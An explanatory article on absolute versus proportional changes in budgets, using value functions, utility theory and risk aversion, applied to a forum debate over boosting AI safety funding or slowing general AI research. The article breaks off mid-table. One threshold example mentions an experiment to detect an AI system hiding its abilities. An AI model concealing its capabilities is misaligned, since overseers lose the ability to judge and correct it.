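# Absolute versus proportional changes in resources: when one percent of a large budget matters more than a multiple of a small one

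## Absolute change, proportional change and the value of each

Absolute change and proportional change both measure how much a quantity, such as a budget or a workforce, has grown or shrunk. The absolute change is the new amount minus the old one, in units such as dollars or people. The proportional change is the absolute change divided by the starting amount, usually given as a percentage. For a single quantity, both measures show a rise or both show a fall. But when two quantities differ in size, the one with the larger absolute change can have the smaller proportional change. Anyone choosing between changes in the two quantities then needs another way to tell which matters more.

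The figures in this example come from an online argument about AI safety funding. One budget grows tenfold, from $1 million to $10 million, a gain of $9 million or 900 percent. Another falls from $10 billion to $9.9 billion, a loss of $100 million or 1 percent. The large budget changed about eleven times as much in dollars, but the small one changed 900 times as much in percentage terms.

### Value functions

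None of those figures measures how much good or harm the money does. Measuring that requires a value function v, which assigns to each amount x of a resource a number v(x) for how good or bad it is to have that amount. A change from x to y is then worth v(y) − v(x). The marginal value at x is the value that one more unit adds, which for a smooth function is the slope v′(x). When a change is small, its value is close to the marginal value multiplied by the absolute change. When a change is large, the slope varies between x and y, so the full difference v(y) − v(x) has to be calculated.

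Four shapes of value function cover most of what people have in mind when they argue about amounts and percentages.

A linear function has the form v(x) = a·x, so a change from x to y is worth a·(y − x), and changes of equal amounts are equally valuable. For example, if a charity buys mosquito nets at $5 each and can always find another family that needs one, an extra $1 million buys 200,000 nets whether the charity started with $1 million or $100 million.

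With a logarithmic function, v(x) = a·ln x, a change from x to y is worth a·ln y − a·ln x, which equals a·ln(y/x). This value depends only on the ratio of new to old, so equal percentage changes are equally valuable. Going from $1 million to $2 million adds about 0.69a, and so does going from $100 million to $200 million, although the second increase takes a hundred times as much money. The marginal value is a/x, so a dollar added to a $1 million budget adds a hundred times as much value as a dollar added to a $100 million budget.

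A power function, v(x) = x^p with p between 0 and 1, lies between those two. With p = ½, the value is the square root of the amount. If amounts are measured in millions of dollars, a budget of $1 million has value 1, a budget of $4 million has value 2 and a budget of $100 million has value 10. Adding one unit of value takes $3 million for the $1 million budget and $21 million for the $100 million budget, since 11 squared is 121. Returns diminish faster when p is smaller.

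A threshold function has v(x) = 0 below some amount T and v(x) = V from T upwards. Suppose a vaccine trial costs $50 million and is useless unless fully funded. A fortyfold increase in the fund, from $1 million to $40 million, achieves nothing, but an increase of about 1 percent, from $49.5 million to $50 million, makes the trial possible. The marginal value is zero on both sides of the threshold, so someone who looked only at the effect of the next dollar would nearly always conclude that the money was doing no good.

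The shape of the value function determines how much a $100 million budget must grow to add as much value as a small budget that rises from $1 million to $4 million, if the same function applies to both.

| Value function | Marginal value at x | Value of a change from x to y | New money the $100 million budget needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, a·x | a | a·(y − x) | $3 million |
| Power, √x | 1/(2√x) | √y − √x | $21 million |
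| Logarithmic, a·ln x | a/x | a·ln(y/x) | $300 million |
| Threshold at T | 0, except at T | V if the rise reaches T, otherwise 0 | Depends on T |

The shape of the value function is enough to compare changes in two budgets only when both budgets have the same value function. Two budgets that buy different things may each have logarithmic returns, one worth a·ln x and the other b·ln x. If b is fifty times a, a 1 percent change in the second budget matters fifty times as much as a 1 percent change in the first. If a budget pays for something harmful, its value function slopes downwards, so cutting the budget is a gain.

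### Measures between amount and percentage

Analysts don't have to choose between the two classical measures, absolute and proportional change. Brauen, Erpf and Wasem (2020), in *On Absolute and Relative Change*, imagine a company that sells one product through five channels. Sales rise from 500 to 570 in channel II and from 140 to 210 in channel III. Both gain 70 units, but that is a 14 percent gain for channel II and a 50 percent gain for channel III. Channels I and IV both double, from 10 to 20 and from 35 to 70. Channel V goes from 80 to 135, which is not the largest gain on either measure.

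To put all five channels on one scale, the three authors set some modest requirements for a score. It should be a straight-line function of the new amount, zero when nothing changes, and never negative for growth or positive for decline. The ratio between the scores of two changes should not depend on the unit of measurement. They prove that, apart from a constant multiplier, the only formulas that fit have the form (y − x)/x^λ, the absolute change divided by a power of the starting amount. Setting λ = 0 gives the absolute change and λ = 1 gives the proportional change. At λ = ½, channel V scores highest, at 6.15, channels III and IV tie at 5.92, and channels I and II score 3.16 and 3.13.

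The argument for λ = ½ is that doubling the absolute change at a fixed percentage then counts as much as doubling the percentage at a fixed amount. This symmetry between the two measures is not evidence about sales. If the company earns the same profit on every unit, it should set λ = 0 and be indifferent between channels II and III. Brauen and colleagues themselves write that the choice of λ depends heavily on the context.

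Their second formula is more useful for decisions. Percentages do not add up over successive changes (two rises of 50 percent make a rise of 125 percent), and they are lopsided, since going from $1 million to $10 million is a rise of 900 percent but going back is a fall of 90 percent. The log-ratio, ln(y/x), has neither problem. It is about 2.30 on the way up and −2.30 on the way down, and for small changes it is almost the same as the percentage. On this measure, a tenfold rise equals about 231 successive rises of 1 percent, not 900. Brauen and colleagues use the expression (y^(1−λ) − x^(1−λ))/(1−λ) to extend the idea to the whole range between the classical measures. It becomes the log-ratio at λ = 1.

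Apart from a constant factor, that expression is the difference between two values of a power function with p = 1 − λ. Choosing a measure of change from this family therefore means choosing a value function, even if unintentionally. Comparing budgets by amount treats returns as linear, while comparing them by log-ratio treats returns as logarithmic. Most of the disagreement is about returns between these two. Wakker (2008) reports in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family* that researchers fit utility functions to data most often with the power family, which has the logarithm as its limiting case.

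The two formulas agree for small changes and differ for large ones. At λ = ½, channel V still ranks first under the second formula, at 5.35, but channels III and IV are no longer tied. Channel III scores 5.32 and channel IV scores 4.90, because channel IV doubled and its marginal value fell as it grew.

### Why differences in value are what count

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the outcome is uncertain. It gives each possible outcome o a utility, U(o), and says to choose the act with the highest expected utility. The expected utility of an act A is the sum over all outcomes of P(o)·U(o), where P(o) is the probability of the outcome if one does A. Money matters only through the utilities of the outcomes it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with an example from Daniel Bernoulli,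 who argued in 1738 that each further ducat is worth less to a person the richer that person is. A ticket that costs 9,000 ducats gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The bet is the same in ducats for everyone, but it may be sensible for a rich man to buy the ticket and not for a pauper. With logarithmic utility, which Bernoulli assumed, buying it raises expected utility only for someone with more than 49,500 ducats.

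The best choice depends on the size of the gaps between utilities. In an example from the same encyclopedia entry, a walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Suppose staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry with an umbrella 5 and getting soaked 0. The umbrella then gains 5 if it rains and loses 5 if it does not, so its advantage is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1, and the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, their order is the same, but the umbrella gains only 2 if it rains and loses 4 if it does not. Its advantage is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

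Some decision theorists treat the difference in utility between acts as the basic quantity. As Meacham explains in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, the standard method is to calculate the expected utility of each act and then find the differences between them. In a rival theory from the philosopher Colyvan, the difference in each possible state of the world is multiplied by that state's probability, and the results are added up. The two methods agree for ordinary choices but differ for games with infinite expected utility. The St. Petersburg game pays 2^(n−1) units of utility if a coin first lands tails on toss n, and the Petrograd game pays exactly one unit more however the coin falls. Both games have infinite expected utility, so the standard method ranks them equally even though the Petrograd game always pays more.

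Uncertainty about a threshold smooths out expected returns in the same way. If the vaccine funder does not know what the trial will cost, raising the fund from x to y is worth V times the probability that the cost lies between those amounts. If every cost up to $100 million is equally likely, each extra $1 million adds one percentage point to the chance of success, so expected returns are linear up to that limit. If the cost is equally likely to fall within each successive doubling, expected returns are logarithmic.

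Utilities carry less information than dollars do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and who is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a ¾ chance of Cardiff and a ¼ chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok must be ¾. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 puts Bangkok at 4 and describes the same preferences equally well. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales, so the step from Bangkok to Cardiff is always a third of the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok. But ratios of levels depend on the scale, and Cardiff is worth 1.33 times as much as Bangkok on the first and 1.25 times as much on the second. These ratios would mean something only if there were a reason to assign zero to one option rather than another.

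A budget has a natural zero, so "10 percent more money" means the same in dollars and in yen, but "10 percent more value" means nothing until someone has justified a zero for value. The lottery method fixes each person's scale separately, so a unit on one person's scale has no set size on another's. Comparing the value of changes to two budgets therefore requires one scale that covers both.

### Elasticity

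Many studies of research or production measure output, such as papers, patents or patients cured, instead of value. Output has a natural zero, so percentage changes make sense for both input and output. Economists use them to define elasticity, the percentage by which output changes when an input rises by 1 percent. For an output g(x), the exact definition is g′(x)·x/g(x). A power function x^p has elasticity p at every amount. With p = ½, a 1 percent larger budget yields about half a percent more output, whether the budget is $1 million or $1 billion. Elasticity describes small changes and can't be scaled up to large ones, so doubling the budget raises output by about 41 percent rather than 50 percent.

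The definition of elasticity implies that the marginal output of a dollar equals the elasticity times the average output per dollar so far. A laboratory that has produced 200 results on $100 million, with an elasticity of ½, has averaged two results per million and can expect about one from the next million. Two fields with the same elasticity can therefore differ greatly in what an extra dollar buys, so a funder cannot choose between them on elasticity alone.

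### Amount, effect and cost

Arguments about small and large budgets tend to conflate three questions: how much the resource changed, what the change does, and what it cost to bring about. The size of the change, in dollars or in percent, can be read from accounts. Judging what the change does requires a value function, based on evidence about what the money buys. Cost is separate from both. A donor who adds $9 million to a small budget pays $9 million. A campaigner who persuades the owners of a $10 billion budget to cut it by $100 million might spend $1 million or $500 million, and the amount can't be inferred from the size of the cut.

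Anyone deciding where to put their own effort needs to combine the last two answers into value per unit of cost, (v(y) − v(x))/c, where c is what the change costs them. A change worth 6 units for $3 million returns 2 units per million, and one worth 10 units for $20 million returns half a unit per million, so the more valuable change is the worse use of money. The usual mistake is to infer the cost from the percentage. One percent here is $100 million of salaries and equipment, and the people who depend on that money may fight hard to keep it, even though the percentage is small.

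## Ten times the safety research or one percent less AI research

The two budgets in the first example come from a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Commenters on a post about AI safety policy were debating why so few people who worried about AI called for slowing it down. They distinguished safety research, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, from general AI research, which aims to make the systems more capable.

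One commenter thought that any method of slowing the field would antagonise most AI researchers and slow them down very little. Another doubted that slower progress would be safer, and said that general AI research was orders of magnitude larger than safety research, so the same effort would make a much bigger difference to safety research. From these two points, the second commenter concluded that safety work was at least hundreds of times more effective than slowing AI research.

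The reply used the difference in size to argue for slowing down. If general AI research is so enormous, even a small change in the field's safety norms might greatly narrow the gap between it and safety research. Someone asked whether this meant comparing absolute differences instead of proportions. They objected that research has diminishing returns because people solve the easiest problems first, so going from $1 million to $10 million makes a much bigger difference than going from $10,001 million to $10,010 million.

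The commenter who had raised the idea then supposed that the same effort could either speed up safety research by 1000 percent or slow general AI research by 1 percent, by spreading norms of caution. The slowdown might be worth more because there is so much general AI research. In dollars, the choice might be between the two changes in the first example, from $1 million to $10 million and from $10 billion to $9.9 billion. (The first change is actually a 900 percent increase.) The commenter acknowledged that this seemed to assume that amounts matter more than proportions, and did not know whether they do. The last person to reply pointed out that diminishing returns are also an assumption. Most fields have them, but some have thresholds, or stretches where each extra dollar achieves more than the one before.

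The low-hanging-fruit objection does not answer the restated proposal, because it assumes $9 million on each side. With equal amounts, any diminishing returns favour the smaller budget. The restated proposal compares $9 million with $100 million, so safety research is the better choice only if returns diminish fast enough to make up for an 11-to-1 disadvantage in dollars.

The same disagreement arises over the "gap" between the budgets, which can mean their difference or their ratio. The difference starts at $9,999 million. Cutting AI research by one percent reduces it by $100 million, while increasing safety research tenfold reduces it by $9 million. The ratio starts at 10,000 to 1. The increase in safety research lowers it to 1,000 to 1, but the cut lowers it only to 9,900 to 1. Which gap matters depends on how the two kinds of research counteract each other.

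### The calculation for each shape

A simple way to compare the options is to apply the same value function v to both budgets, counting safety research as good and general AI research as bad. With amounts in millions of dollars, increasing safety research tenfold is worth v(10) − v(1). Cutting general AI research by one percent is worth w·(v(10,000) − v(9,900)), where w is the weight on general AI research. The middle columns of the table use w = 1, and the last column gives the weight at which the two options tie.

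| Value function | Safety research grows from $1 million to $10 million | General AI research falls from $10 billion to $9.9 billion | Weight w for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9 | 100 | 0.09 |
| Power, p = 0.75 | 4.62 | 7.51 | 0.62 |
| Square root, p = 0.5 | 2.16 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Power, p = 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.025 | 31 |
| Logarithmic | 2.303 | 0.01005 | 229 |

With linear returns, cutting general AI research by one percent is worth 11 times as much as increasing safety research tenfold. With logarithmic returns, the safety increase is worth more unless general AI research carries more than 229 times the weight of safety research. Between these cases, value can be modeled as the budget raised to a power. At equal weights, the two options are then worth the same when the exponent is about 0.69, which means that doubling a budget raises its value by about 61 percent. Someone should prefer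 the safety increase over the cut only if they expect a smaller gain from doubling a research budget.

Nobody in the thread offered evidence for a particular exponent, though studies of medicine and computer chips have measured how research output grows with funding. An exponent of 0.69 is moderate, so someone can accept diminishing returns and still favour the cut. At p = 0.75, for example, returns diminish, but the cut is still worth 1.6 times as much as the growth.

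Whatever the shape of the returns, the cut removes $100 million and the growth adds $9 million, so the cut is better if the average dollar it removes would have done more than 9 percent as much harm as the average new safety dollar does good. This is often easier to judge than the exponent, because it depends on what the dollars pay for. The projects that a 1 percent cut would end may be quite unlike the average project in the field.

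### What equal weight assumes

The meaning of a weight of 1 depends on the shape of the returns. With linear returns, it means that a dollar of general AI research does exactly as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good, which is hard to believe when many people in the field work on things like translation or medical imaging. With logarithmic returns, it means that doubling both budgets leaves the world no better and no worse. A person could easily reject the first assumption and accept the second, so the rows of the table differ in more than how fast returns diminish.

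The relative weight of safety and capabilities research also matters when judging whether an AI company does more good than harm. A commenter on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, put safety spending at $0.1 billion and spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion. The commenter reasoned that a company adding comparable effort to both should speed up safety more, and so deserves to succeed. If the company adds $100 million to each, safety spending doubles and capabilities spending rises by 0.05 percent. With logarithmic returns, the company does net good unless capabilities research carries about 1,390 times the weight of safety research. With linear returns and equal weights, the two additions cancel out.

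The argument also depends heavily on the word "comparable". If the company spends $10 billion on capabilities for every $100 million on safety, capabilities spending rises by 5 percent, and the weight needed for a tie falls from about 1,390 to about 14.

The thread also moved from speeds to dollars as if they were the same. With square-root returns, a 1 percent smaller budget lowers output by only about 0.5 percent, so a real 1 percent slowdown requires a cut of about $199 million. A real tenfold speed-up of safety research requires a budget of $100 million instead of $10 million. If output is what counts, the speed-up is worth 9 times as much as the slowdown, compared with 4.3 times when the changes are in dollars, but it also requires far more money.

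### How much safety research there was to begin with

The size of a proportional change depends on the starting amount, and people disagree about how to count safety research. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* argues that the usual figures are too low because they leave out universities. Some capabilities research overlaps with work on the safety of present systems, which overlaps with work on the safety of much more powerful ones. Part of what looks like general AI research therefore also helps with long-term safety.

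Suppose this academic work is worth an extra $19 million of safety research. Adding $9 million then raises the total from $20 million to $29 million, an increase of 45 percent instead of 900 percent. With logarithmic returns, the value of the addition falls from 2.30 to 0.37, and the cut becomes the better option once general AI research has 37 times the weight of safety research, instead of 229 times. The break-even exponent falls from 0.69 to 0.60. With linear returns, the result stays the same because it doesn't depend on the starting amount.

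The overlap also weakens the case for the cut. If some general AI research contributes to safety, a cut across the whole field removes some of that contribution. A careful advocate of slowing down would target the projects that contribute least to safety, which is harder than spreading a general norm of caution.

### Thresholds on each side

Suppose researchers can find out whether an AI system is hiding its abilities only by running an experiment that costs $8 million. Raising the safety budget from $1 million to $10 million would pay for it. If the experiment costs $12 million instead, that 900 percent increase is not enough, but raising the budget by a further 20 percent would cover it.

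On the other side, suppose that developers can build some dangerous kind of system only if the field spends at least $9.95 billion a year. Cutting the budget from $10 billion to $9.9 billion stops them, so a 1 percent change prevents the whole harm. If they need only $9 billion, the cut makes no difference. If the field is growing, the cut only postpones the danger. At 20 percent growth a year, the field makes up a 1 percent loss in about 20 days.

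Nobody knows where such thresholds lie, so the comparison depends on the chance of crossing one, as with the vaccine trial. Suppose the safety threshold is somewhere between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely. The growth to $10 million then has a one in three chance of crossing it. If the threshold for general AI research is equally likely to be anywhere between $5 billion and $15 billion, the cut has a 1 percent chance of making the difference. The cut is then better only if crossing the general research threshold matters more than 33 times as much as crossing the safety threshold.

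Those guesses spread probability evenly over ratios for the safety threshold and evenly over dollars for the other one. If every dollar amount between $1 million and $1 billion is equally likely for the safety threshold, the growth has only a 0.9 percent chance of crossing it, slightly less than the cut's chance. Thresholds therefore leave the disagreement about amounts and percentages unresolved, because people can still disagree about whether to spread their uncertainty over dollars or over ratios.

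### Whether less AI research is good

All the figures so far depend on the assumption that less general AI research is an improvement. The commenter who favoured safety work gave two reasons to doubt this. First, if powerful AI would end existing dangers such as nuclear war, getting it sooner would mean fewer years of exposure to them. Second, developers who reach powerful AI sooner would have less computing hardware to run it on, which could make the transition less disruptive.

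Competition between countries is another reason. In comments collected as *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that if the United States slows down without a solid international agreement, its rivals will catch up, and the closer race will leave less slack for work such as alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Another commenter replied that the rival might feel less hurry and pause too, or might gain such a large lead that it had even more slack. Shulman considers both possible but less likely.

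Matthew Barnett, in the same discussions, doubts that the best pace for society is much slower than the present one. He grants that racing developers have an incentive to take too much risk, but notes that they also bear a large share of the danger themselves. He adds that export controls, tariffs and perhaps future AI regulation can push toward too much caution, because the politicians who impose them get the credit while the whole world shares the harm from delay. Shulman replies that even people who believe AI is very risky will take more risk than they want to, for private gain or because they dislike what their rivals would do. So the two disagree partly about whether slowing down is desirable and partly about who would have to do it.

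Others presume the opposite. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2022) has no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow some AI research, but she thinks the first guess should be a strong "probably" and that people should think for a decent while before ruling it out. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* goes further and ranks slowing down among the most effective and robust ways to reduce risk, on the grounds that nobody would need to fear superintelligent AI if everyone stopped building it.

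But we can't infer much about a 1 percent cut from the benefit of a complete stop. With linear returns, the cut delivers 1 percent of the full benefit, and with square-root returns it delivers about half a percent. With logarithmic returns the fraction is undefined, because the logarithm falls without limit as the budget approaches zero. A logarithmic function can describe budgets near the present ones, but not a complete stop.

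### The discount for uncertainty about direction

The commenter who raised these doubts also showed how to include them in the calculation. If slowing down has a 60 percent chance of being good and a 40 percent chance of being bad, with an effect of size M either way, its expected value is 0.6·M − 0.4·M = 0.2·M. That is a fifth of what it would be if slowing down were certain to be good. In general, the multiplier is 2q − 1, where q is the probability that slowing down is good, so it is 0.8 when q is 90 percent and zero when q is 50 percent.

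The factor of one fifth assumes that slowing down would do as much harm in the bad case as it does good in the good case. If it would do half as much harm, the multiplier at 60:40 odds is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If it would do one and a half times as much harm, the multiplier is zero. Someone who believes that faster AI merely delivers benefits a little sooner, while slower AI might prevent a catastrophe, should not accept the factor of one fifth just because the odds are 60:40.

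Multiplying the value of the cut by 0.2 doesn't change which option is better under linear or square-root returns. With linear returns, the cut is still worth 20 against 9, and it stays ahead as long as q is above 54.5 percent. With square-root returns, its value falls from 0.50 to 0.10, and the extra safety research is worth about 22 times as much. The break-even exponent rises from 0.69 to 0.90, so even mildly diminishing returns are enough to favour safety research at equal weights.

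Safety research may also need a discount, because some safety techniques might make AI systems more useful and so speed up development. If a person therefore puts the odds that a safety project helps at 90:10, its value falls to 0.8 of the original figure, and the relative discount on the cut becomes a quarter instead of a fifth.

The odds also vary with the method, so a single figure of 60:40 can't describe every way of slowing down AI. In a comment on Grace's essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage noted that the term "slowing down AI" covers very different measures, including reducing investment in computing power, restricting access to it, showing more restraint in releasing systems and persuading people to switch from capabilities to safety. Restraint in releasing a finished system, for example, doesn't necessarily let a rival country catch up in research.

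### Hundreds of times more effective

The claim that safety work is at least hundreds of times more effective combined the fivefold discount with the difference in size. It was about what one can do with given resources, so whether it is true depends on how much general AI research an advocate can remove with the money that would otherwise go to safety. The next table shows how many times more valuable safety research is for $9 million of effort, at equal weights and after the discount. The middle column assumes that the effort removes $9 million of general AI research, and the last column assumes that it removes $100 million, as in the restated proposal.

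| Value function | $9 million removed | $100 million removed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 | 0.45 |
| Square root | 240 | 22 |
| Logarithmic | 12,800 | 1,150 |

The factor of five follows from the odds and the assumption of equal size, but the rest needs further premises. When each dollar of effort removes one dollar of research, safety work is at least 200 times as effective if the exponent is about 0.52 or lower, which is a plausible but substantial assumption. Under the restated proposal, the exponent has to be about 0.2 or lower. With linear returns, the claim is false in both columns, and in the last column the cut is worth more than twice as much as the growth.

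The claim therefore depends on quickly diminishing returns and a weight on general AI research that is not too high, as well as on the difference in size. A field can be 10,000 times as large as another and still offer the same value per dollar. If the weight is 100, the square-root figure of 240 falls to 2.4.

### What the same effort can buy

The proposal assumed that a 1 percent slowdown takes no more effort than a tenfold increase in safety research. The first objection in the thread was that it takes far more, because AI researchers would resist. Grace's essay gives a reason not to accept this objection too quickly. She observes that people respond to enormous difficulties in technical alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, and thinks they should not be much less ambitious about slowing down. This is a fair point about how hard people have looked, but it is not an estimate of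 the effort required. If a 1 percent slowdown takes ten times as much effort as the increase in safety research, the linear advantage shrinks from 11 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1, before any discount for direction.

Antagonising researchers could also damage safety research itself. Commenters warned that people who now regard AI safety as harmless or important might turn against it if they came to see its supporters as enemies of their work. How much this matters again depends on the shape of the returns. With logarithmic returns and equal weights, losing 1 percent of the safety budget, or $10,000, would cancel the benefit of cutting AI research by 1 percent. With square-root returns, safety research would have to lose about three quarters of its budget to cancel the benefit. With linear returns, losing all $1 million would cancel only a hundredth of it.

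Persuading people to switch from capabilities to safety, one of Brundage's examples, changes both budgets, so it avoids the choice between them. Moving $100 million of work would cut general AI research by 1 percent and raise safety research from $1 million to $101 million. At equal weights and without the discount, that is worth 200 with linear returns, 9.6 with square-root returns and 4.6 with logarithmic returns, more than either original option in every case. But it would be hard for a $1 million field to absorb a hundred times as much work at once, and moving $100 million of people and equipment may be much harder than spreading a norm of caution. Moving only $9 million is worth 18 with linear returns, far less than the 100 from the 1 percent cut.

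## A doubled income and a one percent raise

In the comparison of AI budgets, the tenfold increase in safety research had its largest lead under logarithmic returns. The oldest argument for a logarithmic value function is about personal wealth. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954; Latin original 1738) proposes that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has.

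### From small gains to the logarithm

Bernoulli compares two people who live off their fortunes. One has 100,000 ducats, which bring in 5,000 ducats a year, and the other has the same fortune and income in half-ducats. He thinks it clear that a ducat means exactly as much to the first person as a half-ducat means to the second. A whole ducat therefore adds twice as much utility for the second person as for the first.

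This would be conclusive if the second person also paid half as much for everything, because a half-ducat would then buy them what a ducat buys the first. But both people pay the same price for bread, so the second is poorer, and the example doesn't show how much more a ducat means to them. If utility is the square root of wealth, a ducat is worth about 1.4 times as much to the richer person as a half-ducat is to the poorer one. Bernoulli's example therefore illustrates but does not prove his hypothesis, which he calls only "highly probable".

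The logarithm follows from the hypothesis by integration. Let x be a person's wealth and y their utility. A tiny gain dx adds utility dy that is proportional to the gain and inversely proportional to wealth, so dy = b·dx/x for some constant b. The utility of a large gain is the sum of these tiny additions between the starting wealth a and the final wealth x. The integral of 1/x is the natural logarithm, so y = b·ln(x/a).

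With b = 1, an extra $1,000 adds ln 2 = 0.693 for someone on $1,000 a year. For someone on $100,000 it adds ln 1.01 = 0.00995, about one-seventieth as much. The first extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to the poorer person as to the richer one, but the last is worth only about 50 times as much because the poorer person's income has almost doubled by then.

A percentage gain depends on what the starting amount includes. Bernoulli counted everything that helps to satisfy a want, even the ability to earn. A beggar who collects ten ducats a year would refuse fifty ducats to give up begging for good. If he would accept a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats, even if he has no money. If the person on $1,000 also grows food worth $1,000, an extra $1,000 is a gain of only 50 percent and adds 0.405 instead of 0.693.

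### A million small raises

With logarithmic utility, a one percent raise adds about 0.00995 to one person's utility, and doubling an income adds about 0.693. A million one percent raises therefore add about 9,950, as much as doubling the incomes of about 14,400 people. This is true whatever the two groups earn.

If the million people earn $50,000 each, their raises total $500 million. If one of them received the whole sum instead, that person's income would grow about ten-thousandfold, but the gain in value would be only ln 10,001, or 9.2, which is less than a thousandth of the 9,950 gained from everyone's raises. A small percentage increase in a large total can therefore add a lot of value if the money belongs to many people, because each person has their own curve and is still on its steep part. If a single recipient had the whole $50 billion, a one percent rise would add just 0.00995.

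The same issue affects the $10 billion spent on general AI research. The earlier calculation, with its break-even weight of 229, treated the field as one recipient. But suppose the field consists of 1,000 teams with $10 million each, where each team has its own logarithmic returns and no team duplicates another's work. A one percent cut to every team then counts for 1,000 times as much, and the break-even weight falls to 0.23. Real teams overlap, so the right figure is probably between these two.

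Summing over people goes beyond Bernoulli's argument. He recognised that one ducat can mean more to some people than many ducats mean to poorer people, but he set this aside because he was considering one individual at different levels of wealth. His cousin Nicolas Bernoulli accepted the theory for a man who values his own prospects, but thought the case was different when a third person, somewhat like a judge, has to value them fairly. A government or donor choosing between a million small raises and 14,400 doubled incomes is in the judge's position.

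*Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) describes two rules that such a judge could follow. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's utility. The prioritarian rule gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. It applies a function to each person's utility that rises ever more slowly, then adds the results. For example, the judge could count a utility of u as −e^(−u). If u = ln x, this equals −1/x, so the social value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of income. One percent raises for a million people on $50,000 are then worth as much as doubled incomes for about 400 people on $1,000, compared with about 14,400 people under the utilitarian rule. Both rules require gains in utility to be comparable between people, and the prioritarian rule also requires levels of utility to be comparable.

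### Gambles in dollars and gambles in percentages

Bernoulli also used the logarithm to work out who should buy insurance. A Petersburg merchant is waiting for a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in a hundred sink on the route, so his expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. With logarithmic utility, he should buy it only if his other wealth is less than about 5,043 rubles. If the cargo and the premium both doubled, the cutoff would double too. His wealth therefore affects the choice when the cargo and premium are fixed amounts in rubles, but not when they are fixed percentages of what he has.

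Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, and Arrow (1965), in *Aspects of the theory of risk-bearing*, developed a way to describe such patterns for any utility function. It starts from the risk premium, the amount a person would give up to avoid a gamble whose average gain is zero. For a small gamble, the premium is about half the gamble's variance multiplied by −u″(x)/u′(x), where x is wealth, u′ is marginal utility and u″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. This ratio is called absolute risk aversion. Multiplying it by x gives relative risk aversion, which replaces it in the formula when the gamble and the premium are measured as shares of wealth.

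If a person's choices between gambles stated in dollars never depend on wealth, their absolute risk aversion is a constant, c. Each extra dollar then lowers marginal utility by the same percentage, so u′(x) is proportional to e^(−cx). Integrating gives linear utility if c is zero and exponential utility otherwise.

If a person's choices between gambles stated as percentages of wealth don't depend on how wealthy they are, their relative risk aversion is a constant, usually written η (eta). Each extra one percent of wealth then lowers marginal utility by about η percent, so marginal utility u′(x) is proportional to x^(−η), where x is wealth. Integrating gives a utility function that is logarithmic if η is 1 and a power function with exponent 1 − η otherwise.

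If a person's choices never depend on wealth in either sense, then c = η/x at every level of wealth x, which is possible only if both constants are zero. So only linear utility gives both translation invariance (choices stay the same when everyone's wealth rises by the same amount) and scale invariance (choices stay the same when all amounts are multiplied by the same number). *Special Conditions on Risk Attitudes* (Harvey, 1987) derives the same two families of utility functions without assuming that utility is smooth.

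Translation invariance has strange consequences for anyone who dislikes risk. In another of Bernoulli's examples, a player with 100 ducats stakes 50 on a fair coin. With logarithmic utility, the bet is worth as much to him as having √(50 × 150) = 86.6 ducats for certain, so he would pay up to about 13 ducats to avoid it. A player with 200 ducats would pay only about 6 to avoid the same bet. With exponential utility, which is translation invariant, someone who would pay 13 ducats to avoid the bet when he has 100 would still pay 13 when he has a million. Similarly, the economics teaching site EconPort explains that investors with constant absolute risk aversion keep the same dollar amount in risky assets however rich they become, while those with constant relative risk aversion keep the same percentage. Economists generally find constant relative risk aversion more realistic.

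Under scale invariance, a person accepts the same percentage gambles at every income, but equal percentage raises can still differ in value. With square-root utility, a one percent raise adds ten times as much value at $100,000 as at $1,000. Harvey gives a stricter test that only logarithmic utility passes. The person must be indifferent between keeping their wealth and an even chance of multiplying or dividing it by any given factor, such as two or three. Someone with square-root utility would take these gambles, and someone with η = 2 would refuse them.

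### How fast the marginal value of income falls

The constant η is also the percentage by which the marginal value of income falls when income rises by one percent. Economists most often estimate it from how people save. If extra income is worth much less to people when they are richer, they prefer steady spending and postpone spending only if the interest rate is high. If an interest rate one percentage point higher makes their spending grow 0.6 percentage points faster, η is 1/0.6, or about 1.67. Economists also estimate η from how demand for food responds to income and price, how much insurance people buy, how progressive income taxes are, or how happiness in surveys varies with income.

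Six happiness surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005 gave values from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26. British evidence from taxes, saving, consumer demand and happiness gave a combined estimate of 1.5, with a confidence interval that excluded 1, the value the Treasury was using. A later meta-analysis of 1,711 estimates from 158 studies of the United States and Britain found a mean of 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.18 to 2.05. All these estimates are above 1, so marginal value probably falls faster than the logarithm implies.

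The difference between 1 and 1.61 matters little when comparing similar incomes but a great deal when comparing very different ones. The next table shows how much more an extra $1,000 is worth to someone on $1,000 than to someone on $100,000. The last column shows how many people on $1,000 would need their incomes doubled to match the benefit of one percent raises for a million people on $50,000.

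| η | Value of $1,000 at an income of $1,000, relative to $100,000 | Doubled incomes that match a million raises |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 1 | 500,000 |
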